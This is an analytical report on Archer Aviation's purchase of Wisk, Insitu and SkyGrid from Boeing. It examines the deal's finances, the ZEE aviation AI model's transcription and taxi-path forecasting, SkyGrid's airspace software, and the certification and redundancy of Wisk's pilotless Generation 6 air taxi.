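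The arrangement, as Goldstein describes it, favours Boeing. He said on Archer's August call that Archer would own the intellectual property and share it back with Boeing for flight controls, autonomy and "several other areas". He hoped that Archer would finish products that Boeing's subsidiaries had started and pass some of the results back. Archer would then be doing development work for Boeing, paid for mostly by Archer's other shareholders. James Kirby of JPMorgan asked whether Boeing's access also extended to ZEE, SkyGrid and Halo. Goldstein talked about partnership and future products but did not say that it did.

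Boeing also took on some risk by exchanging full ownership of three businesses for about 16.5% of Archer, which owns them along with Midnight, Halo and ZEE. If Midnight fails, Boeing's shares will lose value even if Wisk and Insitu do well. Boeing no longer operates the businesses, but it can still benefit at fairly low cost if the technology works.

### The critics' case

None of the six analysts who asked questions on the August call objected to the deal, and three congratulated Archer on it. The most direct criticism comes from the stock-rating website InTickers, where *Archer Aviation Inc. (ACHR) Stock Analysis* of 22 August 2026 warned of "heavy dilution and execution risks".

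InTickers did not oppose the deal, though. It rated the shares a "hold" and estimated their fair value at $11.36 when they traded at $6.43. They closed at $3.51 on the day Archer completed the purchase, less than a third of that estimate. InTickers was right to warn about the risks but seems to have given them too little weight. The fall is weak evidence against the deal itself, because the shares were slightly higher in late August than on the day of the announcement.

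Archer issued shares to pay for the three businesses, which left its earlier shareholders with about 83.5% of the combined company. Leaving the warrants aside, this dilution hurts them only if the businesses account for less than the other 16.5% of the company's value. At the closing-day price, the combined company was worth about $3.3 billion, so the businesses had to be worth about $545 million to Archer for those shareholders to break even.

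Insitu alone would be worth $545 million if it were valued at about 2.7 times its annual revenue. But critics can reply that Wisk may have a negative value to Archer if Archer keeps paying engineers whose work never reaches a customer. Insitu would then have to be worth more than $545 million to make up for Wisk.

Archer also gave up the chance to sell the same shares for cash, which would have raised at most $545 million at $3.51 each. Archer forecast a fourth-quarter loss of $185 million to $205 million on adjusted EBITDA, its own measure of operating results, which leaves out some costs. At that rate, the cash would have covered eight or nine months of losses. A critic who thinks Archer's main task is to get Midnight approved might say that selling the shares would have been a better use of them. Archer would answer that Insitu can keep earning money after that cash would have been spent.

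Archer's net loss grew from $217.7 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $263.2 million in the second, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation (ACHR) Q2 2026* (2026), and to $274.6 million in the third, according to EconoTimes' *Archer Reports $274.6 Million Third-Quarter Loss on $5.1 Million Revenue* (2026). Wisk did not cause these losses, which all came before the deal closed.

In August, Amit Dayal of H.C. Wainwright asked how Archer would contain its spending while managing Boeing's businesses as well as its work with Anduril. Goldstein said he couldn't discuss much while the transaction was pending. He mentioned Wisk's similar aircraft design, possible outside funding for defence research and Insitu's cash, and called a similar cost structure "the goal". Archer's staff cuts in December are a more concrete answer, but they also reduce what it gets from Wisk.

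Savi Syth of Raymond James asked how the engineering teams would work together during the first year and when the benefits would appear. Goldstein replied that there would be "an exploratory period" and gave no date. That was reasonable for a deal announced that morning, but it left largely open how the four companies would be combined. Edison Yu of Deutsche Bank congratulated Archer and asked what it planned to do with all the assets it had collected, including the patents of the failed air taxi developer Lilium.

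Goldstein answered that the earlier purchases were different because Archer had cheaply bought technology that had cost closing companies hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The distinction is fair, but it also helps the critics. A company can buy patents and leave them unused, whereas Wisk and Insitu came with employees, customers and work in progress. The earlier purchases are therefore little evidence of whether Archer can combine working businesses.

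Archer now also owns two air taxi designs, Midnight and Wisk's pilotless Generation 6. Both have twelve propellers, six of which tilt. Goldstein presents this similarity as an advantage, and said that if any two companies in the industry could combine, it would be Archer and Wisk. Wisk had sued Archer five years earlier over this kind of resemblance.

The resemblance between Generation 6 and Midnight should make it easier to move Wisk's software to Midnight, but it also reduces what Archer gains from owning both aircraft. A critic could say Archer bought a whole aircraft programme to get the software and the engineers. Goldstein's plan largely supports this view, since it puts Wisk's technology on Halo first and then on future versions of Archer's air taxi, and gives Generation 6 no role of its own.

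Boeing's willingness to sell is a reason for doubt. It had owned Wisk outright since 2023 and knew far more about its prospects than Archer could learn before signing. If Wisk was close to a valuable product, Boeing had good reason to keep it. Boeing accepted shares instead of cash, but that is only partly reassuring. If the businesses turn out to be worth $100 million less than Archer thought, Boeing bears about $16.5 million of the loss through its stake, and Archer's other shareholders bear the rest. Goldstein's point about size is a better answer for Insitu and SkyGrid than for Wisk, since self-flying technology could matter a great deal to a maker of airliners. Boeing's continued access to the technology is a better answer for Wisk.

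The last objection is that "physical AI" is a fashionable name for a drone maker and an air taxi developer. This objection has little published support, and InTickers even used "physical AI" as its own description of Archer. But it has some merit, because nearly all of the new revenue comes from Insitu's drones and support for them, while Archer doesn't expect its AI products to start earning money until 2027. If investors pay more for AI companies than for drone makers, the label could make Archer's shares look more valuable than its current business justifies.

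Archer doesn't always use the physical AI label. In November Goldstein called the company an "end-to-end aerospace and defense platform", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation* (2026). AIN reported that Archer used the phrase "diversified aerospace and defense platform" when the deal closed. Critics would probably find those descriptions easier to accept.

### The three disputed questions

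Archer's supporters and critics disagree about what the AI adds. Archer needs ZEE, SkyGrid and Wisk's software to do something together that customers will pay for and could not get from the separate companies. Otherwise, Archer may still own a sound drone business, but it would have little reason to call the combined business a platform.

Supporters and critics also disagree about whether Wisk's technology can enter service. Goldstein's plan allows for military use years before the FAA accepts a passenger aircraft without a pilot, so success on Halo would justify some of the price even if Generation 6 never carried a paying passenger. If the technology enters service on neither kind of aircraft, Archer will have issued shares for patents and a team it has already begun to cut.

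The remaining dispute is about whether Insitu can pay its way. Archer says Insitu already covers its own costs, but Goldstein also wants it to grow quickly enough to offset a meaningful part of the cost of bringing Midnight to market and reduce the number of shares Archer has to sell.

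## What Archer's AI model and SkyGrid's software do

Archer has described two uses of ZEE, its AI model for aviation, in some detail. ZEE transcribes radio calls between pilots and air traffic controllers, and it forecasts where aircraft on the ground at an airport will go over the next few minutes. As of early December 2026, Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes an app for pilots, and Midwest Air Traffic Control Service, which runs control towers, were still preparing to introduce the transcription. SkyGrid's traffic software is probably further from everyday use, since much of it is for pilotless aircraft that do not yet carry passengers.

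### What goes into ZEE

When Archer (2026) announced ZEE in July, it listed ZEE's inputs as position broadcasts from aircraft, controllers' radio, maps and charts, terrain, weather and "aircraft state", which presumably means readings such as speed and heading. The position broadcasts use a system called ADS-B, in which an aircraft determines its position, usually by satellite navigation, and transmits it along with its speed for anyone nearby to receive. Archer gets these broadcasts through a worldwide network of more than 6,000 receivers.

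Combining the data could be useful because each kind has gaps that another can fill. For instance, ADS-B may show an aircraft slowing down near a runway, but not whether the controller told the pilot to stop there or to cross. The radio call contains that instruction. Pilots and controllers already combine this information mentally, and Archer wants software to do the same for every aircraft in the area at once.

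*Archer's Aviation AI Is Heading Into the Control Tower* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Archer built ZEE on more than 100,000 hours of controller radio and 2.2 billion ADS-B positions. How many hours of aircraft movement those positions cover depends on how often Archer recorded each aircraft. They would cover about 610,000 hours at one position a second, or about 6.1 million at one every ten seconds.

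Goldstein said in July that the company that "owns the data and the foundation model" would help lead the industry. But ADS-B is an open broadcast, and flight-tracking companies have collected its data for years. If Archer has a data advantage, it more likely comes from matching radio recordings to the movements of the aircraft discussed in them. That takes a lot of work, but another company with recordings and receivers could do it.

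Nearly 100 researchers and engineers work on Archer's AI, equivalent to about 6% of the company's workforce at the end of 2025. Mario Srouji, who joined from Apple in 2025, leads them. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who previously held senior AI research posts at Meta and Apple, advises them.

Archer designed ZEE to run either on a server or on a device with no internet connection. A server can hold a larger model and combine data from many airports. A device in the cockpit keeps working where the connection is poor, and avoids the delay of sending data to a server and waiting for a reply. The device version is probably smaller, because a tablet has limited memory and battery power, so it may not perform as well as the server version.

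It is also unclear to what extent ZEE is a single model. Transcribing speech and forecasting movement are very different tasks, and ZEE could be two separate networks under one name. That would hardly matter to a controller who just needs a good transcript, but it would weaken Archer's argument that it has a platform, because a competitor could match separate tools one at a time. Archer could settle the question by showing that ZEE forecasts movement better when it also receives the radio calls.

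### How ZEE forecasts movement on the ground

On 5 August, five days before the Boeing deal became public, Archer (2026) announced that ZEE could predict the paths of aircraft on the airport surface "minutes into the future". An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres a second covers 1.2 kilometres in two minutes and may pass several junctions, so the forecast has to account for the different turns it could take.

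Archer's predictor uses a vision transformer to process the layout of the airport. This kind of neural network cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers and relates every square to the others. Archer trained the transformer on high-resolution satellite images to recognise runways, taxiways and aprons (the areas where aircraft park). The rest of the model presumably uses the output to determine where an aircraft can go.

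Choosing among the possible paths is harder. Suppose that an aircraft reaches a junction and turns left with probability 0.6 or right with probability 0.4. In the first case it ends up 100 metres to the left (+100), and in the second 100 metres to the right (−100). A model that gives only one answer, and that engineers train to minimise the squared error, will settle on the average:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20 metres

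The expected squared error of this guess is 9,600 square metres, compared with 16,000 for always guessing left. It is therefore the better answer under the training rule, even though it puts the aircraft on neither taxiway.

Archer avoids this with a method called conditional flow matching. The model starts with random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form a plausible path. Different random numbers can lead to a different path, so the model can produce both turns.

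To train such a model, engineers take a path that an aircraft really followed, written as a list of positions, and call it x₁. They also draw a list of random numbers of the same length, x₀. The simplest version of the method, which the online tutorial *Flow Matching* explains, joins the two with a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

Here t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the list is pure noise, at t = 1 it is the real path, and in between it is a mixture. The direction of travel along the line is always x₁ − x₀. The network, v, receives the mixture xₜ, the value of t and a description of the situation, c, such as the map and the aircraft's recent movements. It has to estimate the direction without knowing x₁. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

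L = E‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

The bars denote the size of the error, and E means the average over many recorded paths, random starting lists and values of t. "Conditional" means that training uses one known path at a time. Archer's release does not specify the straight-line version, but it is a common choice.

After training, the model works without a real path. It draws new random numbers, estimates a direction and moves a little way in that direction, then repeats the estimate and the move until t reaches 1.

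The loss still uses squared error, but this doesn't lead back to the useless average, because the network averages only over the paths that could have produced the mixture it is given. In the junction example, suppose the random starting values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50 metres. These values contain no information about the turn, so at the start the network points them all towards +20. By the halfway stage, a value of +40 has a probability of about 99.9% of belonging to a left turn, and the network directs it to almost exactly +100.

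With a perfectly trained network, starting values above about −13 metres end on the left taxiway and lower ones end on the right. About 60% of the random draws are above −13, so the model produces left turns about 60% of the time and right turns about 40%.

Warning software can then compare each possible path with the paths of other aircraft. In the example, if another aircraft is about to block the right-hand taxiway, the chance of a conflict is up to 40%. The single average path would not have shown this risk.

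Rare mistakes are harder to predict. Suppose one pilot in a thousand wrongly turns onto an active runway. Even if the model has learned that probability correctly, 100 sampled paths have about a 90% chance of including no such turn. The model can draw more paths, but that takes more computing power. Training data also contain few examples of serious mistakes. The forecast may therefore change only after the aircraft has begun to turn, which leaves less of the "time to react" that Srouji promises.

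Radio instructions could improve the prediction if the predictor uses them. A controller's instruction to turn left should raise the probability of a left turn from 0.6 to nearly 1. But a model that relies too heavily on instructions will miss a wrong turn by a pilot who mishears one. It would be safer to forecast from the aircraft's movement as well and raise a warning when the movement doesn't match the instruction. Archer has mentioned "a myriad of inputs" but hasn't listed those for the surface predictor.

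### What Archer has shown

Archer began testing the predictor at Hawthorne Airport, near Los Angeles, which it has controlled since late 2025. It compared the early results with real tracking data and described them as "strong", and it had started larger tests. The August release contains no error figures, and the technical details are in a post on Archer's blog.

An average error in metres would not be enough to judge the predictor, because many aircraft on the ground are easy to predict: they are parked or following the usual route. Some researchers score a model by only the closest of its several forecasts. In the junction example, a model that always predicted both turns would get a perfect score by this method, even if its probabilities were reversed. Controllers need to know how often aircraft take a path that the model gives a 60% chance, how early the software warns of real conflicts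 and how often it gives false warnings.

The tool could be unusable if it gives too many false warnings. The airport at Oshkosh, Wisconsin, handled more than 87,000 takeoffs, landings and other operations in 2025, according to Faisal. If the software gave a false warning on 1% of them, controllers there would get about 870 a year, or more than two a day, and might start to ignore the warnings. At 0.1%, they would get fewer than two a week, which is probably tolerable.

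Hawthorne is also a small airport with a single runway. A model that works well there may do worse at a large hub, where runways cross and dozens of aircraft move at once. Archer could test this on public data. Academic researchers have released more than 70 terabytes of surface-movement records from 48 US airports, and a benchmark for comparing forecasts at some of them. They have already examined how well a model performs at airports outside its training data. Archer could publish a score on the same benchmark without releasing its code.

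NASA, the US space agency, has shown one useful way to test such a system. It evaluated its own machine-learning model of airport surfaces in North Texas, then ran it in Houston in "shadow mode", meaning that the software made live predictions for arrivals and departures but nobody acted on them. This let the researchers check whether the model behaved in real time as it had in training. The model helps to choose better routes before departure. Preventing a collision is more urgent, so a collision warning needs at least as much testing.

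To show why the work matters, Archer pointed out that runway-related incidents account for 30% to 40% of aviation accidents worldwide. Many of those involve a single aircraft running off the runway during landing or takeoff, which a forecast of conflicts between taxiing aircraft would not prevent. There is a market for runway safety tools, but this one could prevent a smaller share of accidents than Archer's figure implies.

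### Who plans to use ZEE

ForeFlight's planned feature would transcribe each radio call offline on an iPad and keep a log for the pilot to check. AIN's *Archer, Jeppesen ForeFlight To Bring ATC Transcription to Mobile Devices* (2026) describes the feature as the first phase of the partnership.

Pilots repeat important instructions so that the controller can catch mistakes. The two companies said that these readbacks contain errors more than 25% of the time when a call has four or more instructions. A transcript could help, but only if it is very accurate. If a model gets 95% of words right and its errors are independent, it will transcribe a 15-word instruction perfectly only 46% of the time. At 99%, it will do so 86% of the time. Some mistakes are harmless, but a wrong altitude or runway number is not, and a pilot may trust the text more than their own memory.

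Noisy or hurried calls are probably hard for software as well as people, so transcripts may be least reliable when pilots most need them. ForeFlight was testing ZEE on real radio recordings in November, and the companies expected to share more details in early 2027. Ryan (2026), in *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions*, accordingly called it a "proposed integration".

Midwest Air Traffic Control Service announced its agreement on 1 December, the day the Boeing sale closed. The company operates more than 100 air traffic facilities in the United States and abroad, including towers it runs under contract to the FAA. *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the company's staff would search transcripts of radio calls and replay them alongside aircraft movements. They would use the records to investigate incidents, write reports, check the quality of their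 work and create training exercises.

This is a sensible early use for a new model, because staff can listen to the original recording if the transcript looks wrong. Midwest's president, Glen Martin, said ZEE would let teams put together investigations and reports "almost instantaneously". *Oshkosh ATC Provider Plans AI Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the company also wants "real-time event data". This use would be more demanding if controllers relied on the data during live traffic, but Midwest described no use in which ZEE would keep aircraft apart.

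| Use of ZEE | Partner | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of radio calls for pilots | Jeppesen ForeFlight | ForeFlight measuring accuracy |
| Searchable records for tower staff | Midwest Air Traffic Control Service | Agreement announced, no start date |
| Forecasts of movement on the ground | Not yet named | Archer testing at Hawthorne |

Some press coverage made the Midwest agreement sound further along than it was. Faisal's headline named Oshkosh as the starting point, but the article reported that the companies had not named the first towers or disclosed a timetable or price. Even at an assumed $100,000 a year for each of 100 facilities, Midwest would pay Archer $10 million a year, about a twentieth of Insitu's revenue. The agreement may help Archer more by showing other customers that controllers find ZEE useful.

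### What SkyGrid's software does

Controllers direct aircraft largely by talking to pilots, which works poorly when nobody is aboard. SkyGrid and Eve Air Mobility's *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility* (2025) argues that relying on voice would limit how many highly automated aircraft could fly. SkyGrid's alternative is to send data to the aircraft from the ground.

The core of the system is a detailed digital model of the airspace. In a summary of its plans, SkyGrid (2025) wrote that the model would cover current and expected traffic, weather, airspace structure and ground infrastructure. Operators could use it to plan a flight and to change the plan when conditions change.

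One planned service would track low-flying traffic. Uncrewed aircraft would use the data to stay well clear of others even when no controller was separating them, according to SkyGrid's *Air Navigation Service Providers One Pager* (2025). The service needs to detect both aircraft that broadcast their position and those that do not, so ADS-B receivers alone are not enough. The data must arrive quickly because an outdated position could send an aircraft the wrong way. Wisk's flight software is a separate product that controls the aircraft from on board.

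SkyGrid did not think this tracking service needed the kind of AI behind ZEE. In slides on the website of the US National Academies, SkyGrid (2025) judged "classical approaches" sufficient and gave the example of a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when the true situation is uncertain. The software assigns a probability to each possible situation, updates the probabilities after every measurement and picks the action with the best expected result. For example, if a collision is rated 10,000 times as bad as a detour, an aircraft should take any detour that removes a collision risk of more than 1 in 10,000.

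Engineers can inspect the costs and probabilities in such a method, which should make it easier to check than a large neural network. Archer presents the deal as an AI story, but the traffic software it bought can do some of its main work without modern AI, which is an advantage for safety.

Boeing's August announcement described SkyGrid as having "built a leading" traffic management system, whereas SkyGrid's 2025 summary described a system that the company was still developing. The two are not necessarily in conflict, since SkyGrid may have finished parts of it in the meantime. Its recent agreements are mostly about preparation:

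- In February 2026 SkyGrid and Port San Antonio, a Texas business campus with an airfield, agreed to explore how new types of aircraft could operate there, according to Military Aerospace's *Boeing subsidiary SkyGrid targets AAM integration at Port San Antonio, Texas* (2026).
- In May it signed a memorandum of understanding with ENAIRE, which manages Spain's air traffic, to exchange knowledge and develop technology. SkyGrid has also publicised a feasibility study by Boeing and the Saudi aviation authority.
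- SkyGrid is taking part in research on cooperative separation, in which aircraft and their operators share information to keep apart. It also co-chairs a working group that will help to shape the FAA's plans for digital airspace services.

These give SkyGrid a chance to influence the rules and meet future customers, but none is an order to manage live traffic. That chance matters because regulators have to accept the service before anyone can depend on it.

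The paper SkyGrid wrote with Eve, a rival air taxi developer, sets out two ways to supply such services. A national air traffic authority could provide them itself, using software from companies such as SkyGrid, or delegate the work to outside companies. Delegation would give SkyGrid a larger role, but someone would have to decide who is responsible when the data are wrong. SkyGrid's *Third-Party Service Provider* forecasts advanced services in 2032, with little or no direct involvement by controllers, and ideally under new flight rules that assign these responsibilities. Archer can expect some revenue from studies and simpler data services before then, but the large market Goldstein described seems at least several years away.

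### How ZEE and SkyGrid could work together

SkyGrid's slides, produced before Archer announced ZEE, propose using neural networks to predict traffic and how vehicles will behave. ZEE could do this. SkyGrid's software could show where aircraft are, ZEE could forecast where they are likely to go, and a simpler program could check the forecasts against fixed safety distances. An error by ZEE would then make the traffic plan less efficient, but it should not remove the final safety check.

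Archer could also train ZEE on records from SkyGrid's sensors, which would detect low-flying aircraft that do not broadcast ADS-B. Forecasts for small aircraft and drones would probably improve the most, because ADS-B data cover them less well than airliners.

Archer would need different training data and safety tests to get either benefit, though the mathematics of flow matching would still apply. Archer's surface predictor learned to recognise runways and taxiways, which do not exist a few hundred metres above a city. Aircraft in flight can also change height, and wind affects their paths more.

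SkyGrid's software works with any make of aircraft, but other air taxi companies may not want to share their routes and schedules with a business that Archer owns. The same problem existed when Eve worked with SkyGrid on the 2025 paper, because SkyGrid already belonged to Wisk. However, Archer plans to run SkyGrid within its air taxi and AI unit, so it may need to promise customers that the rest of the unit will not see their data.

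### What the FAA's own AI programme means for Archer

In June 2026, the FAA awarded its largest AI project in air traffic management to another company, Air Space Intelligence. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the contract, which covers two connected systems. Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that it is worth $875 million.

One system, Flow Management Data and Services, will combine flight plans, airline schedules and live positions to estimate where traffic will exceed capacity. The other, SMART, will use those data to adjust schedules and routes before aircraft depart. If storms cut an airport's capacity from 50 arrivals an hour to 40, for example, the software could suggest which flights should leave later or take another route. People at the FAA's command centre would still make the decisions. The FAA planned to begin initial operations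 in the fall of 2026.

Alaska Airlines has used Air Space Intelligence's Flyways software since 2021 to suggest routes to dispatchers, the staff who plan and follow flights from the ground. The airline says Flyways saves about a million gallons of fuel a year, which is less than two gallons a flight across roughly 1,500 flights a day. Delta, United and parts of the US military also use the company's technology.

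Dispatchers at Alaska were sceptical until they saw results, and critics of the FAA project doubt that the software can scale up to the whole country. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) also reported criticism that the project would not solve bigger problems in air traffic control. Archer will face similar doubts and has much less operating experience to answer them.

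The programme supports part of Goldstein's case. Bryan Bedford, who runs the FAA, has complained that none of its facilities can see the whole national airspace in a unified way, and Goldstein told investors something similar about scattered data. The FAA is evidently willing to pay for software that combines the data and makes forecasts. But Archer can no longer expect to supply that software for the national system, at least in the near future, and some of the airlines it wants as customers already use a competitor.

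ZEE's current uses differ enough from those of Air Space Intelligence's systems to leave some room for both. Air Space Intelligence's systems manage the flow of flights, often long before departure, whereas ZEE's surface predictor follows individual aircraft over a few minutes. ZEE also processes what pilots and controllers say.

The FAA has its own tools even for traffic on the ground. Its Surface Awareness Initiative uses ADS-B to show controllers the traffic at their airport, and in September it activated the 100th of 220 planned installations, according to AirPro News' *FAA Activates 100th Surface Awareness Initiative System* (2026). The agency has also announced AI models to identify places with unusually many problems, according to Werner's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* (2026). Archer would have to persuade the FAA that forecasting individual movements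 adds enough to justify another system. It may do better to offer ZEE as an addition to the displays the agency is already installing.

### Whether nearly two million flight hours strengthen ZEE

Boeing and Archer said in August that the three businesses, "with nearly two million combined flight hours", should bring "a deep autonomy foundation" to ZEE. Insitu's drones flew almost all of those hours, although in May Insitu (2026) put the total for its ScanEagle and Integrator aircraft at more than 1.6 million. The difference of up to 400,000 hours could come from test and training flights, other Insitu aircraft or an out-of-date figure.

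Flight hours don't measure how much usable data Insitu has. Insitu could have recorded the aircraft's position, engine readings, commands and camera images, but it may not have kept all of them, especially from flights in the early 2000s. Archer and Boeing have not said how much recorded data there is or what it contains. In their August announcement, they did not promise to train ZEE on the recordings, although Goldstein told investors that Insitu's data would be used in Archer's autonomy work.

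Surveillance flights are also repetitive. An Integrator can spend 13 hours watching an area 500 nautical miles from its base, and many of those hours probably produce similar data. Takeoffs, landings, equipment failures and sudden changes in weather are more informative for a model. Insitu's 175,000 flights should include many of these, but its drones often launch from a catapult and land by catching a rope, which air taxis don't do.

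Ownership of the data may be a larger obstacle. Archer acquired only the rights that Insitu had to what its drones recorded, and those presumably depend on each contract. Armed forces in 35 countries have used Insitu's technology, and a government that pays for surveillance will usually want to control the images and may classify some of them. Insitu also flies missions for customers with its own drones and staff. It is more likely to have engineering data from those flights, but owning the aircraft does not necessarily give it the right to reuse the customer's mission data.

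Flights for the US Navy alone could make up a large part of the record. NAVAIR's *U.S. Navy UAS surpass one million hours in ISR operations* (2025) reports that drones providing surveillance services to the Navy and Marine Corps have flown more than a million hours since 2005. The total probably includes other manufacturers' drones, so it does not show Insitu's share, but Insitu has provided such services to both forces for two decades. Archer may need the Navy's permission to use much of the data from those flights.

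Even with full rights to the data, Archer would find it more useful for some purposes than others. Insitu's drones have flown without satellite navigation, from ships and in bad weather. Records of how their sensors failed and how the software recovered could help Archer with Halo and Thunder, its planned uncrewed aircraft, and with predicting which parts will wear out. Neither benefit depends on military flights resembling civil traffic.

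For ZEE's current products, which handle transcription and surface forecasts, the 100,000 hours of radio and the ADS-B positions are almost certainly far more useful than flight records from surveillance drones. A surveillance drone over the sea does not taxi between airliners, and its flight record contains few examples of a controller instructing a pilot. Archer also has plenty of civil flight data. More than 45,000 flights cross American airspace on a typical day, and if they last an hour and a half on average, they add up to two million hours in about a month.

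Archer could test the claim by training ZEE with and without Insitu's data and comparing the two versions on the same tasks. If the data helped ZEE handle sensor failures, that would support using it in Halo. Better forecasts of civil traffic would be more surprising, and would be a much stronger reason to count drone hours as an asset for ZEE.

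## Whether Wisk's self-flying technology can be certified, and in which aircraft

Generation 6, Wisk's pilotless four-seat air taxi, should be easier to certify because it follows rules written by Wisk's engineers rather than a learned model such as ZEE. But the FAA has not yet approved a passenger aircraft with no pilot aboard, and the only Generation 6 flight that Wisk has described in any detail was a hover. Archer plans to use Wisk's technology first in its uncrewed aircraft, Halo, and has not announced whether Generation 6 will ever enter service.

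### How Generation 6 would fly a trip

One route Wisk advertises runs between Houston's Intercontinental and Hobby airports. Wisk's *Generation 6* estimates that the flight would take 13 minutes and the drive an hour and 46 minutes. The driving estimate must assume heavy traffic.

Before departure, a ground crew helps the passengers board and a fleet manager checks that the aircraft is ready. A "multi-vehicle supervisor" in an operations centre talks to air traffic control and starts the flight. The aircraft then takes off vertically, speeds up until its wing can carry it, and cruises at about 120 knots (138 miles an hour) at 2,500 feet or higher. It has a range of 90 miles with reserves and takes about 15 minutes to recharge.

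Wisk intends to fly under instrument flight rules, which airliners normally use and which allow flight in cloud. Like other aircraft, Generation 6 would have limits on wind and icing, according to Wisk's *Your Questions, Answered*.

A pilot normally looks out for other aircraft, so Generation 6 needs sensors to do this. Several independent systems monitor the airspace in every direction, and software calculates whether another aircraft will come too close and how to avoid it. Some aircraft, including many gliders, do not broadcast their position. Wisk's *From Simulation to Sky* describes a radar that the company is testing to find them.

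The radar's range limits how much time the software has to avoid another aircraft. Two aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each approach one another at about 123 metres a second. If the radar detects the other aircraft 4 kilometres away, the software has about 32 seconds to choose and complete a manoeuvre.

The supervisor is legally the pilot in command, but oversees several aircraft and does not steer any of them by hand. Wisk designed each aircraft to respond to most events without help. The supervisor can send an aircraft to another landing site or order it to land immediately.

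One supervisor can oversee several aircraft only if they seldom need help at the same time. Suppose a supervisor has five aircraft and each needs full attention 2% of the time. If these moments are independent, two or more aircraft will need attention at once about 0.4% of the time, or 14 seconds in every hour. But a thunderstorm that closes several landing sites would affect all five together. The FAA will probably care more about how supervisors cope with that kind of event than with an average hour.

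### What happens when something fails

Generation 6 has three flight computers that run in parallel and compare their results. If one disagrees, the other two outvote it, according to Wisk's *How Autonomous Flight Works*.

Wisk wants its aircraft to be as safe as a commercial airliner. FAA guidance for airliners accepts a failure that would cause a catastrophe no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ an hour. Suppose that each computer fails once in 100,000 hours, so that p = 10⁻⁵. The chance that at least two fail in the same hour is

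3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is within the limit only if the failures are independent. If one failure in a hundred comes from a fault that all three computers share, such as the same software bug, they will fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, a hundred times the limit. Voting would not help, because all three would give the same wrong answer. Engineers can reduce the risk by giving the computers different software or hardware. Wisk describes its three computers as independent but does not say whether they run the same code.

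Wisk has also prepared for the loss of satellite navigation. The aircraft has several GPS receivers and an inertial navigation system from the French company Safran, described in 50skyshades' *Wisk Aero selects Safran SkyNaute inertial navigation system*. An inertial system measures acceleration and rotation to calculate the aircraft's position from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, but its errors grow with time. With an assumed drift of one nautical mile an hour, the aircraft would be about 400 metres off after 13 minutes. That is accurate enough to head towards the right part of Houston but not to find a landing pad, so the aircraft needs other sensors to land. Wisk claims that the aircraft can complete an entire flight without GPS.

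Wisk does not consider the radio and satellite links safety-critical, because if they fail, the aircraft continues to its destination or lands at an alternative site. Controllers already have a procedure for piloted aircraft that lose radio contact, and a pilotless aircraft that follows its plan might be easier to predict. But the supervisor, who is legally in command, could no longer control the aircraft or pass on a controller's instructions. The FAA could not count on the supervisor as a backup, so the onboard software would have to meet the full safety standard by itself.

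Hackers could also try to break in through the links. Wisk encrypts the links in both directions, and the aircraft checks any command or flight plan before following it.

Generation 6 has no parachute, so Wisk relies on redundancy instead. The battery packs are physically separate, and the motors have duplicate windings and controllers. A sick passenger can press a call button to reach a "hospitality manager" on the ground.

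### Written rules or learned behaviour

Wisk says, "The aircraft does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning." An older version of Wisk's answers contains the same sentence. Elsewhere, Wisk describes its decision-making software as "logic-driven" and "procedural-based", with "deterministic outcomes".

"Deterministic" means that the same inputs always produce the same result. A trained neural network can also be deterministic, so the more important difference is that Wisk's engineers wrote the procedures. For example, a rule might tell an aircraft that has lost its link to continue if it has enough battery to reach its destination, and otherwise to go to the nearest suitable site. An engineer can read that rule, argue about it and test cases on either side of the threshold.

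Wisk says its engineers record a real flight and turn it into thousands of simulated ones, with different weather, visibility and traffic, to test the software. They use the results to improve the algorithms that keep the aircraft away from others. People decide what to change, so this is closer to ordinary engineering than to training a model.

"Physical AI" is a poor description of Generation 6. The aircraft senses its surroundings and controls itself, but Wisk denies that it uses AI. Archer could defend the label by using an older, broader meaning of AI that includes rule-based systems, but that meaning would also cover much existing aircraft equipment. Wisk calls its system an extension of the automation that already performs about 93% of pilot functions on airliners.

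The design would let ZEE run outside the flight-critical software, where it could forecast traffic for the supervisor and suggest a different route. The supervisor would decide whether to send the new route, and the aircraft would check it against fixed rules before accepting it. Because either the supervisor or the aircraft could reject a bad suggestion, Archer could probably add ZEE this way without having to certify it as if it were flying the aircraft. Using ZEE to steer would be far harder because it would need that certification.

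### The test record

The more than 1,700 flight tests that Archer and Boeing cite provide very little evidence about Generation 6, because nearly all of them must have used older aircraft. When Wisk (2025) announced Generation 6's first flight, it attributed "more than 1,750 test flights" to earlier work and the previous five generations.

Those aircraft go back to 2011. The fifth, Cora, was in use from 2017 to 2024. The third was a single-seat demonstrator that made 70 flights and, in 2017, became the first eVTOL aircraft to change from hover to wing-borne flight and back with a pilot aboard, according to the Vertical Flight Society. Four pilots flew it. Archer Aviation was therefore wrong to call all the flights "autonomous test flights", though the third generation made only about 4% of them.

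Wisk learned how to build and control this kind of aircraft from its earlier flights, but they are not enough to establish that Generation 6 is safe for passengers. If 1,750 flights of a single unchanged design had produced no serious failure, a standard statistical rule would put the failure rate below 3 in 1,750, or about one in 580 flights, with 95% confidence. That limit is far higher than an airliner's failure rate, and Wisk changed the design several times during those flights.

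Wisk announced Generation 6's first flight on 16 December 2025. The aircraft took off vertically, hovered and made stabilised manoeuvres at Hollister, California. Wisk planned to continue with takeoffs, landings and low-speed flight before trying higher speeds and the transition to wing-borne flight.

Little information is available on Generation 6's progress in 2026. Wisk opened a vertiport (a landing site for eVTOL aircraft) at Hollister to test it (Comoglio, 2026, *Wisk Aero Opens eVTOL Vertiport at Hollister Airport*). Wisk does not appear to have announced a transition to wing-borne flight, which a company would normally publicise, so Generation 6 has probably not made one yet.

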